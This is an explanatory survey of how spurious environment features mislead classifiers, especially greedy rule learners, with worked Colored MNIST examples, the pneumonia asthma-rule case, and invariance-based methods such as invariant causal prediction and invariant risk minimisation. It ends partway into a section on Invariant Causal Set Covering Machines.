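# Spurious environment features in training data and the robustness of learned rules

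## Environments, spurious features and rules

A spurious feature is a property of the data that correlates with the correct answer only under the conditions in which the data was collected. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases, can learn to rely on such a property. It then does well on tests drawn from the same source but fails elsewhere. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) give the usual example in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A neural network can reach a low error on these photographs by classifying the landscape instead of the animal, but it then misclassifies a cow on a beach.

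Most research on the problem concerns neural networks, whose workings are hard to inspect. Rule learners instead output explicit if-then rules. A person can read such a rule and see which features it uses, which has raised hopes that rules resist spurious features or at least expose them. Some researchers think short, readable rules are protection enough, while others think the learner needs to know where each example came from or needs some causal knowledge. Newer work tries to train learners to resist spurious features by planting them in artificial tasks. Still other researchers doubt that a predictor should discard any feature that helps.

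### Environments and kinds of feature

An environment is a set of conditions under which someone collects data, such as one hospital, region, period or measuring instrument. Each environment *e* has its own probability distribution P_e(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y. Pooled data combine examples from several environments with no record of which environment each example came from. Pooling is routine. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits, whose makers shuffled material from different writers so that the training and test portions would look alike. Shuffling also discarded the information about which patterns hold for every writer.

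A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, write this as P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_test(X, Y). Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation, picks the model with the lowest average error on the training examples. This is sound when the two distributions are equal. Under a shift, the model's performance depends on how the distributions differ, and no model can cope with every possible shift.

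A stable feature has the same relation to the label in every environment. For a yes/no feature F, this means that the probability P_e(Y = 1 | F) does not depend on the environment *e*. Papers also call such features causal, invariant or core. A spurious feature has an association with the label that changes from one environment to another. An irrelevant feature has no association with the label in any environment. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the distribution of a stable feature given the label to stay fixed across environments. The two definitions agree for an informative yes/no feature when the share of positive labels is the same in every environment.

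A spurious association exists in the training data. Cows and pasture do appear together in the photographs, and more photographs from the same source would confirm it. An irrelevant feature, by contrast, can mislead a learner only by chance, and this becomes less likely as the sample grows. A coin flip agrees with the label half the time on average, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points in a sample of 20 and less than one point in a sample of 4,000. Pooling environments can also make a spurious feature look irrelevant. For example, a feature that agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 20% in another, equally large one agrees 50% of the time in the pooled data, just as a coin flip would.

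A distribution shift can be fairly harmless if it changes only the mix of inputs and not the right answer for each input. In *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023) study targets that are the sum of a simple function of one feature and a more complex function of another. They prove that ordinary training withstands shifts in the first feature better than standard bounds suggest. But Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) point out in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* that if the training data leave out whole combinations, such as cows in deserts, a model can fit the data perfectly by using the background, even though the right answer for each picture stays the same.

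### Literals, clauses and greedy search

Phua (2026), in *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction*, gives a rule that shows all the parts:

(fever AND cough) OR (chills AND body aches) → flu

A literal is a yes/no feature or its negation, such as "fever" or "not fever". A clause joins literals with AND. A rule in disjunctive normal form (DNF) joins clauses with OR. A DNF rule can express any yes/no function of yes/no features.

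Finding a good rule is harder than stating one. Each feature can appear in a clause plainly, negated or not at all, so 20 features already allow about 3.5 billion clauses. Many rule learners therefore search greedily: they add the literal that looks best at the moment and do not go back. One clean example is the Set Covering Machine, an algorithm from 2002 for learning a single clause. Godon, Bauvin and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines*, print its steps:

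1. Start with an empty clause, which accepts everything.
2. For each candidate literal, count the negative examples it would correctly reject (A) and the positive examples it would wrongly reject (B).
3. Score the literal as U = A − p·B, where the user sets the penalty p.
4. Add the literal with the highest score to the clause.
5. Set aside every example that this literal rejects, because no later literal can change the outcome for it.
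6. Repeat until no negative examples remain or the clause reaches a maximum length.

An outer loop learns a whole DNF rule one clause at a time, a method usually called *separate-and-conquer*. *Efficient learning of large sets of locally optimal classification rules* (2023) describes how the learner finds a clause, removes the examples that satisfy it, and looks for another clause among the rest. CN2 (1989) and RIPPER (1995) both work this way, and the same paper still rates RIPPER as hard to beat on accuracy and simplicity together. Many such learners also prune. *GuideR* (2018), for example, grows a clause one condition at a time, then repeatedly deletes the condition whose removal improves the clause most, until every further deletion would make it worse.

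All these scores come from counts over the pooled examples, without separating them by environment. As a result, Godon and colleagues state, nothing in the Set Covering Machine stops the clause from using spurious associations.

### A worked example: colour and shape

Arjovsky and colleagues built a small test, Colored MNIST, in which the right and wrong features are known exactly. They gave each image of a handwritten digit a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They then flipped this label at random in 25% of cases, so the shape of the digit agrees with the final label only 75% of the time. Finally, they coloured each image red or green to match the final label, except in 20% of cases in one training environment, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test environment.

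Two yes/no features can replace the images in this example. Let *shape* be true when the digit is 5 or more, and *colour* be true when the image is red. Shape is stable and agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour is spurious and agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in use.

Suppose we pool 2,000 examples from each training environment, half of them positive. Colour is true for 1,700 of the 2,000 positives and shape for 1,500. Of the 2,000 negatives, colour is true for 300 and shape for 500. The Set Covering Machine scores colour at 1,700 − 300p and shape at 1,500 − 500p. Colour scores higher for every penalty p ≥ 0, so the machine adds it to the rule first.

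Adding shape to the rule gives the clause "colour AND shape", which accepts 1,275 positives and only 75 negatives, so 94% of the examples it accepts are positive. But it also rejects 725 positives, and its accuracy is 80%, against 85% for colour alone. A user who chooses the maximum clause length by accuracy on held-out pooled data will therefore choose a maximum length of one.

A separate-and-conquer learner that favours pure clauses reaches an equivalent rule less directly. It accepts "colour AND shape" as its first clause and removes the 1,350 examples that clause covers. Among the rest, colour is true for 425 positives and 225 negatives, so the learner adds "colour" as the second clause. This leaves 300 positives and 1,700 negatives, among which the literal "shape" covers more negatives than positives, so the learner stops. The resulting rule, "(colour AND shape) OR colour", is logically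 the same as "colour".

| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Pooled training data | In use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| colour AND shape | 77.5% | 82.5% | 80% | 42.5% |

When colour and shape disagree, colour is right more often, both in the pooled data and in each training environment. So no function of the two features exceeds 85% accuracy on the pooled data, and the greedy search is not at fault, because an exhaustive search over all possible rules would also return "colour". The only warning sign is that colour's accuracy changes from 80% to 90% between training environments while shape's stays the same, and pooling the data hides this difference.

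Neural networks do much the same on the actual images. The network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. Since colour and shape together allow at most 85%, the network must also have memorised some training images. A network that saw only greyscale images scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test, close to the 75% maximum that shape alone allows.

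### When the spurious feature predicts better

Colored MNIST shows the simpler of two reasons why learners use spurious features. The stable feature is noisy and the spurious one is less noisy in the training data, so a learner trained for accuracy relies on the spurious one. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists this among the standard explanations.

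A model that can weigh features against each other can rely on a spurious one to varying degrees. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with numeric rather than yes/no features. A cause X₁ produces Y with noise of variance σ², and Y in turn produces X₂ with noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction of Y from both features gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). With σ² = 10, the weights are 0.09 and 0.91. The noisier the stable relation between X₁ and Y, the more the model relies on X₂, and the weights are wrong in an environment with a different σ².

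*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between reliance on the spurious feature and test error, which implies that using the feature can improve predictions on data from the same distribution. In the example above, a learner that ignores colour loses ten points of accuracy on its training environments, and nothing in the pooled data would justify that loss.

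### When the stable feature predicts perfectly

It is harder to explain why models fail when the stable feature completely determines the label. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made the best-known test of this kind, Waterbirds, by combining photographs of birds with photographs of backgrounds (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). The label is the type of bird, waterbird or landbird, and the spurious feature is the background, water or land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The paper reports worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any group when the test images are grouped by label and background. An ordinarily trained network scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. In the worked example, the colour rule has a worst-group accuracy of zero and the shape rule has 75%. Waterbirds is still used, though it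 is imperfect. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on both the original and a version with corrected labels.

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied why a network would use the background of an image when the bird alone is enough to classify it. They reduced the problem to linear classifiers, with a stable feature that predicts the label perfectly and a spurious feature that takes two values. They found two mechanisms that lead a classifier to rely on the spurious feature. Both involve the split between the majority of examples, in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, and the minority, in which it does not.

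*Geometric skew* concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. Such a classifier uses the smallest weights that still put every example safely on its correct side. On real image data, the necessary size of the weights grows with the number of examples. Classifying everything by the stable features takes large weights, of size ‖w_all‖. Classifying only the few minority examples that way takes much smaller weights, of size ‖w_min‖. It is therefore cheaper to let the spurious feature handle the majority and to spend a little on the minority. With r = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖, and the spurious feature scaled to ±1, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that its weight w_sp satisfies

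1 − 2√r ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/r − 1.

If r is 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8. As the majority and minority become closer in size, r approaches 1 and the upper bound forces the weight towards zero.

*Statistical skew* comes from stopping gradient descent after a finite time. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error. At the start all examples have about the same influence, so the first steps increase the spurious weight in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the share of examples in the majority. This increase is 80% of its maximum when p = 0.9 and zero when p = 0.5. Later steps could undo it, but they are small because the errors are small by then. The excess weight shrinks roughly like 1/ln t with training time t, so halving it requires squaring the training time.

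Nagarajan and colleagues isolated this second mechanism by taking two copies of the same images and adding a spurious feature that matched the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. They then duplicated the matching copy until it outnumbered the other ten to one. Duplication doesn't change the geometry of the data, but networks trained on the imbalanced set relied more on the spurious feature.

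Increasing model size can raise error on minority groups. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of increasing size while giving the minority groups extra weight. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while the large ones, which fitted the training data perfectly, exceeded 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6% and the best large one 42.4%. Their explanation is that a large enough model can get every training example right by using the spurious feature for the majority and memorising the exceptions, which requires less memorising than using a noisy stable feature for everyone. In simulations, the harm from increasing model size disappeared when the groups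 were equally large, and also when noise replaced the spurious feature. Removing majority examples helped large models more than giving the minority extra weight did.

Whether larger models are less robust depends on the task. In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) varied the difficulty of artificial tasks. They found that larger networks were more robust when the stable boundary was learnable but complicated, and more vulnerable when the classes overlapped so that no boundary on the stable feature could separate them perfectly, especially with few counterexamples. On easy tasks, ordinary training remained robust until about 99% of the examples came from the skewed distribution. This result is less pessimistic than the one for margin-maximising classifiers, and it suggests that the mechanisms of Nagarajan and colleagues, though real, may do limited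 damage on easy tasks.

Recent theory has focused on complexity. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a two-layer network trained on data whose label is the exclusive-or of two inputs (true when exactly one of them is true). A third input agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. They prove that the network learns this third input first, exponentially fast, and that the growth of this shortcut in the network then suppresses learning of the exclusive-or. If λ shrinks fast enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 1 on examples where the third input agrees with the label and to 0 on the rest. Without the third input, the same amount of data, up to small factors, would have been enough to learn the exclusive-or. When λ is constant, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually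 learns the exclusive-or without forgetting the shortcut. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a related condition, in a different simplified model, under which the network learns a spurious feature faster than the stable one early in training. The spurious feature must be strong enough in the input and frequent enough in the data.

The training procedure also affects how much a network relies on spurious features. Barsbey and colleagues found across many datasets and architectures that a larger learning rate, the size of each training step, reduces this reliance. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares plain stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a newer optimiser that learns features at a more even pace. On digits with one spurious pixel, stochastic gradient descent was more robust when the pixel was faint, and Muon was more robust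 when it was bright.

### Which causes carry over to rule learners

A rule learner of the kind described above has no weights, margins or learning rate, so geometric skew in its exact form, the 1/ln t decay, and the effects of optimiser and step size apply only to gradient training. Rule learners are clearly better off in one case, when a single stable literal predicts the label perfectly. That literal rejects every negative and loses no positive, so no imperfect literal can match its score, even if the majority examples are duplicated ten times.

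That guarantee holds only if the data contains at least one counterexample. If a spurious feature agrees with the label 99% of the time, a sample of 50 examples has about a 60% chance of containing no counterexamples. The two literals then tie, and the choice between them is arbitrary.

The colour rule is the better predictor whatever the training method, because it classifies more of the pooled examples correctly. Any learner that maximises accuracy on pooled data will therefore favour this spurious rule, and measured failures of rule ensembles and decision trees support this.

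A preference for simplicity carries over as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as the search for the shortest description of the data. The total cost of a model is the number of bits needed to write it down, plus the number needed to correct its predictions on N examples:

cost = L(model) + N × (average bits per label).

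This formula does not involve gradient descent, and it fits a rule learner that penalises length at least as well as it fits a network. Suppose a perfect stable rule takes 30 bits more to write down than the colour rule. Colour is right 85% of the time, which leaves about 0.61 bits per label to correct, so the stable rule gives the shorter total description after about 50 examples, and the colour rule does before that. The noisy shape feature of Colored MNIST leaves 0.81 bits per label, so it never overtakes colour in this way. If the two rules are equally long, more data only widens colour's lead. Marty and colleagues also predict that with very many examples, learning complicated cues that identify the environment begins to shorten the total description, and robustness drops again. Their experiments with neural networks on a modified Colored MNIST followed the predicted sequence.

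Greedy search can also add a spurious literal when the stable rule needs more than one literal. Suppose the label is yes exactly when *a* and *b* are both true, with 3,000 positives and with 3,000 negatives spread evenly over the other three combinations. Colour agrees with the label 85% of the time, independently of *a* and *b*. Literal *a* rejects 2,000 negatives and loses no positives, so it scores 2,000. Colour rejects 2,550 negatives but loses 450 positives, so it scores 2,550 − 450p. With p = 1 that is 2,100, so the learner adds colour first, then *a* and *b*, and ends with "colour AND a AND b". This clause is 92.5% accurate in training but only 55% accurate once colour agrees with the label 10% of the time. With p = 2 the learner finds the perfect clause, "a AND b", directly. Pruning would also recover it from the p = 1 result, since deleting colour improves accuracy on the training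 data. Pruning doesn't help in the colour-and-shape example, because colour is the last literal that pruning by pooled accuracy would delete.

The exclusive-or that LaBonte and Muthukumar study is even harder for greedy rule learners. Each of its two inputs, taken alone, is true for half the positives and half the negatives, so neither helps to separate them. The learner therefore adds colour first. Adding either input afterwards leaves the proportion of positives at 85%, so a learner that requires each new literal to help will stop there. The exact rule, "(a AND NOT b) OR (NOT a AND b)", has only four literals, and a search over pairs would find it. The outcome resembles the one LaBonte and Muthukumar prove for networks, but the cause is that the search considers one literal at a time, not competition between weights.

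Rule learning also has a counterpart to memorisation. Twenty irrelevant yes/no features have over a million combinations, enough to single out almost any individual example. A DNF rule of unlimited length can therefore start from colour and add a clause for each positive example that colour misses. Capping the length removes these memorised exceptions but leaves the colour literal in the rule.

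## The view that short, readable rules are protection enough

The case for readable rules is that a person who knows the field can read what the learner produced, recognise a literal that should not be there and delete it. If a learner returns the rule "colour" for a task about digits, any reader can see that it is wrong. The reader can also draw on knowledge that the training data lack. The best-known example comes from a 1990s medical project.

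### The asthma rule

Researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to lower the cost of treating pneumonia by identifying patients who could safely stay at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods for doing this. Their data covered 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. They trained the models on 9,847 of these patients, using 46 features such as age, asthma and blood pressure, and tested them on the remaining 4,352.

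One of the eight methods was a rule learner. According to Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, it learned this rule on one of the project's datasets:

asthma → lower risk of death

Caruana (2017), who worked on the project's neural network, writes in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the rule turned up one night and the team asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals usually admitted them at once, often straight to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients.

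The model was supposed to help decide who gets that treatment. If it sent asthma patients home, they would lose the care that had kept them alive. Asthma is therefore a spurious feature, because its association with survival would change once doctors acted on the model. The data contained no patients treated at home, so Cooper and colleagues say they had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. The test patients had all been in hospital too, so testing could not expose the problem. Comparing the 78 hospitals would probably not have helped either, if all of them treated asthma aggressively. But a doctor could see the problem just by reading the word "asthma" in the rule. This is the strongest point in favour of readable rules, since a reader can foresee what would happen in an environment nobody has data from.

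The team could easily remove the rule, but deciding whether to use the neural network, their most accurate model, was harder. On one dataset it had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random survivor.) The team assumed that the network had also learned the asthma pattern. They knew ways to fix that, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they could not tell what else it had learned. Caruana and colleagues explain that it might also have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, if pregnant women received extra care. The team rejected the network and chose readable models such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

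Readable models were nearly as accurate as less readable ones on the data that Cooper and colleagues used. They measured the death rate among the patients each model predicted would survive, and the rates for all eight models were within one percentage point of each other.

### Correcting a model through its explanations

Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020) tested this kind of correction under controlled conditions in *Right for the Right Concept*. They built CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple objects. In its three-class version, every scene in the first class contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always grey in the training images but has a random colour in the test images. The second class has a similar flaw in the material of a sphere, and the third has none.

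In their model, one network turns each image into a table listing each object's shape, size, colour and material, and a second network predicts the class from the table. An explanation lists the table entries that mattered most, so a user can object to "grey" directly. These explanations use the same vocabulary of named features as if-then rules, although the model does not output such rules.

| Model | Validation images (cube still grey) | Test images |
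|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image network | 99.6% | 70.3% |
| The same, corrected by marking image regions | 99.7% | 70.8% |
| Two-part model | 98.6% | 81.7% |
| The same, corrected through its table entries | 100.0% | 91.3% |

Marking regions barely helped, because the grey cube is the right object to look at and only its colour is misleading. Correcting the model through named features gained almost ten points. This method added a penalty during training that pushed the model's explanations towards the true class rules.

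A single instruction never to use grey raised accuracy on the first class from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Since the classes are equally large, accuracy on the other two must have fallen by about 13 points on average, so the instruction evidently changed more than the use of grey.

Stammer and colleagues simulated the user in these experiments and supplied the correct class rules themselves. Their results show that a model can use correct feedback, but not whether a person would have noticed the grey cube.

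A successor from 2025 did involve real feedback. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) study networks that first score an image for readable concepts, such as "beach" or "grass", and then predict the label from the scores. A user marks the concepts that should play no part. Deleting them is not enough, for two reasons: the remaining concepts may carry some of the same information, and a model that relied heavily on the deleted ones may have little else to go on. So the method retrains the model:

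1. Score every training image for the deleted concepts.
2. Make a copy of these scores and the labels in which the labels are shuffled, so that concepts and labels are unrelated.
3. Train a classifier to estimate the probability η that an example comes from the shuffled copy, and give each original example the weight η/(1 − η).
4. Alter some of the images in which concept and label agree, for instance by adding a patch of bamboo to a waterbird on water.
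5. Retrain on the weighted and altered images.

With feedback from people and from a language model, this raised worst-group accuracy by up to 26% over the original model.

The same lesson applies to rules. If a rule consists only of "colour", deleting "colour" leaves nothing, and the learner has to run again. The weights in step 3 would work for a rule learner that counts examples. If colour agrees with a balanced label 85% of the time, each exception gets a weight of 3.33 and every other example gets 0.59. Colour is then right for half the total weight and shape is still right for 75%, so the learner chooses shape. But someone has to identify colour as the spurious feature before these weights can be calculated.

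Deleting a feature from the data before training has the same difficulty. Caruana argues that removing asthma from the pneumonia data would not solve the problem. The 46 features also included wheezing and chronic lung disease, and the model could have learned part of the pattern from those. He recommends keeping features like asthma and editing the finished model.

People also edit rules that did not come from data. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a system for checking contracts against company policy, legal experts corrected the meaning of a single literal in one rule and removed literals from another that raised false alarms. In a third case, they left a correct rule alone and recorded an exception for one contract. Experts can evidently make precise corrections when they see the rule and have a reason to examine it.

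### What readers miss

Someone has to read all the rules, and there may be many. The pneumonia project had hoped for a model that a physician could work out on a piece of paper, an ideal described in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995). The rule learner that Cooper and colleagues evaluated instead produced 738 candidate rules, from which a second program selected between 90 and 427 per model. The rules were short, averaging about 2.3 conditions each, but they voted on each patient, so deleting one rule removed only one vote.

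The rule learner also missed some patterns in the data. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more accurate readable model, which adds up one curve per feature and a few terms for pairs of features. It reproduced the asthma pattern and also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. They suspected, but had not confirmed, that the cause was again earlier and more aggressive care. Caruana also includes heart disease among these patterns, and notes that the rule learner had found no rules about chest pain or heart disease. He believes the neural network had learned both patterns. If so, a team that checked the rules, fixed the one about asthma and then trusted the network would have put other patients at risk.

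People may also overlook a fault in a model small enough to take in at a glance. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, who estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a model. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its output. The simplest version used two features:

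price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The formula overprices apartments with too many bathrooms. It values a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms at about $1.5 million, of which $700,000 comes from the two extra bathrooms. The experiments tested whether people would notice the error and move away from the model's price.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the three-bathroom price |
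|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 1,250 | people corrected it less (p = 0.003) |
| 2. Prices scaled down to US levels | 750 | people corrected it less (p < 0.001) |
| 3. Own estimate before seeing the model | 1,000 | no significant difference (p = 0.85) |
| 4. No warning about the unusual layout | 397 | people corrected it less (p < 0.001) |
| 4. With a warning | 403 | no significant difference (p = 0.996) |

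People who saw the two-feature formula were better at predicting the model's output, so they did understand it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted them from the odd apartment. For a less unusual apartment with two bathrooms, seeing the formula did not significantly change how far people moved from the model's price in the first two experiments.

The participants were laypeople using a linear formula, so the results may not carry over to doctors reading rules. They also judged one apartment after another, whereas the pneumonia team examined the model itself before anyone used it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues examined their own model when they designed the study, saw its large weight on bathrooms, and built the unusual apartments to exploit it. The experiments are therefore weak evidence against expert review before deployment, but stronger evidence against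 relying on users to catch a bad rule case by case.

### Why "asthma" stood out and a laboratory code would not

The asthma rule was easy to catch because it contradicted what every doctor knows. A reader has no reason to object to a spurious literal that agrees with medical knowledge.

The same database recorded blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory value that rises with kidney damage, heart failure or internal bleeding, as 0 if it was normal or if the patient's record did not mention it. Most patients had a 0, and the later model of Caruana and colleagues gave them a lower risk. The researchers infer that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. A rule learner could express this pattern as "urea normal → lower risk", and a doctor would probably approve the rule, even though its condition partly reflects which patients doctors chose to test. In a hospital that orders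 fewer tests, some very ill patients would also have a 0, and the rule would assign them a lower risk.

Heart rate was coded the same way, and 91% of patients had a 0. Caruana and colleagues noticed this because the curve for heart rate looked strange. When they checked, they found no recorded values between 40 and 120. A rule would have hidden this gap, because Cooper and colleagues grouped heart rates of 124 or less into a single normal category, and a literal built on that category looks ordinary. To catch such a problem, the reader needs to know how the hospital database was filled in as well as what the feature means medically.

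Language models can now do some of the reading. In *MoRE-LLM* (2025), a language model reviews rules extracted from another model and removes those that contradict domain knowledge or each other. This makes checking hundreds of rules practical, and it might well catch "asthma". But the model would have no grounds to reject "urea normal" without information about the coding. Such a filter can also delete a surprising but correct rule.

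### What a preference for short rules does

Short rules are easier to read, so many learners penalise length. This affects which rule they choose, and the effect can favour the spurious feature. Suppose a learner minimises

cost = error rate + λ × number of literals,

where λ ≥ 0 is the penalty for each literal. A single spurious literal with error rate e_s competes with a stable clause of k literals with error rate e_c. The stable clause costs more by

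(e_c − e_s) + λ(k − 1).

If the spurious literal has a lower training error than a clause of two or more literals, it scores better whatever the length penalty λ, because it is also shorter. With error rates of 10% for the literal and 12% for a three-literal clause, the gap between their scores is 0.02 + 2λ, which grows as the penalty increases.

The penalty can even reverse a correct choice. If the stable clause has an error rate of 8%, a learner that ignores length selects it. With the penalty, the gap becomes −0.02 + 2λ, so the learner selects the spurious literal once λ exceeds 0.01. Unlike a fixed λ or a fixed maximum length, a penalty based on total description length, like the one Marty and colleagues analyse, becomes less important relative to errors as the data grow.

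A preference for short rules helps when the spurious pattern is longer than the stable one. If it takes four literals to identify patients from a particular hospital, the learner will choose a single stable literal with the same error rate instead. But the same preference makes simple spurious patterns more attractive, and asthma is a single literal. The Pittsburgh rule learner also searched from general rules to specific ones and kept a new rule only if it covered at least one new case. Once it had accepted the asthma rule, it could not keep a more careful rule about a subset of asthma patients.

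The rule learner, the logistic regression and the later additive model are all readable, and all three learned that asthma lowers risk. Decision trees are also readable, and in a controlled test they relied on spurious features in every run. Readability gave the Pittsburgh doctors a chance to detect the asthma rule, but it did not stop the rule learner from producing it.

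## The view that the learner must be given environments or causal knowledge

The Pittsburgh doctors could object to the asthma rule because they knew something that was not in the data. Other researchers would rather give such knowledge to the learner, so that it does not produce the rule. The simplest kind is a record of which environment each example came from. In the colour-and-shape example, a learner with this record can detect that the accuracy of colour changes between environments while the accuracy of shape does not. Other methods rely on a partial diagram of causes and effects, or on an assumption about what changes between environments. A learner needs some such information because two situations with different stable features can produce identical pooled data.

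### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, supplied the idea behind much of this work. Take all the direct causes of a label. If someone interferes with any other part of the system except the label itself, the distribution of the label given those causes stays the same. This need not hold for a set of features that leaves out a cause or includes an effect of the label. Peters and colleagues therefore search for sets that do have the property:

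1. For every set S of features, test whether P_e(Y | X_S), the distribution of the label given those features, is the same in every environment *e*.
2. Discard the sets that fail.
3. Return only the features that appear in every remaining set.

Their main version assumes the label is a number that depends linearly on its causes. A quick form of the test fits one regression to all the data, then checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment. In gene-knockout experiments, for example, the activity of one gene varied more when the researchers had disabled other genes. After accounting for a second gene's activity, they found no significant difference. So the empty set of features fails the test for the first gene, and the set containing only the second gene passes.

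The method's guarantee comes from its last step, which outputs only the features common to all the sets that pass the test. If the test wrongly rejects a valid set at most 5% of the time, the set of true causes passes with at least 95% probability. Whenever it passes, every feature in the output must belong to it. So the output contains only true causes at least 95% of the time, however many other sets pass by mistake.

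Because of this caution, the method may return very little. In the colour-and-shape example, it discards {colour} and {colour, shape} because the label's relation to colour differs between the two environments. It keeps {shape}, but it also keeps the empty set, because half the labels are positive in both environments. These two sets share no features, so the method returns nothing. If one environment contained more high digits than the other, the empty set would fail and the method would return shape. A user who only wants a predictor could pick the most accurate surviving set, which is {shape}, but the guarantee does not cover that choice. With a single environment, the empty set always passes, so the method always returns nothing.

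Nobody has to know what differs between the environments, but the difference must not directly affect the label. Peters and colleagues also mostly assume that no hidden variable influences the label. If the records do not name environments, an analyst can use causal knowledge instead and split the data by any variable that cannot be an effect of the label, such as one that comes earlier in time. A hospital could split its patients by date of admission, which a later death cannot influence. The guarantee still holds, although such a split may reveal nothing.

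The number of sets is a practical obstacle. Twenty features already have more than a million subsets, and the method tests each one.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Testing sets of features does not work for photographs, where no single pixel has a stable meaning. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation for such data. A network Φ turns each input into features, and a classifier *w* predicts the label from them. The same *w* must be the best possible classifier for those features in every training environment. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, write the objective as

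minimise (1/|E|) Σ_e R_e(Φ, w), subject to w ∈ argmin_v R_e(Φ, v) for every training environment e,

where R_e is the average loss in environment *e*. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so the practical version drops the constraint and adds a penalty, λ‖∇_w R_e‖², which is zero when *w* is already optimal in *e*.

The constraint rules out colour in Colored MNIST because no single weight on colour is optimal in both training environments. With colour coded as +1 or −1, the best weight for a logistic classifier is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 in the first environment and ln 9 ≈ 2.20 in the second. The best weight for shape is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 in both.

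However, the constraint does not rule out a spurious feature that separates the classes perfectly throughout training. Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, construct a case with two numerical features, one stable and one spurious. The stable feature determines the label except for some random noise. The spurious feature is +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative examples in the first training environment, and +0.5 and −0.5 in the second. A classifier that uses only the sign of the spurious feature therefore satisfies the constraint and makes no training errors. In the test environment the signs are reversed, so the classifier gets every example wrong.

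Noisy spurious features also cause problems if there are many of them. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a linear model with unlimited data from each environment, the method recovers the stable predictor if there are more training environments than spurious features, and otherwise relies on spurious features. Fifty spurious features would therefore require at least 51 environments, far more than most datasets record.

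### Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines

Godon and colleagues applied the same principle to a rule learner. Their Invariant Causal Set Covering Machine keeps the Set Covering Machine's greedy search and scoring, and adds tests that compare environments.

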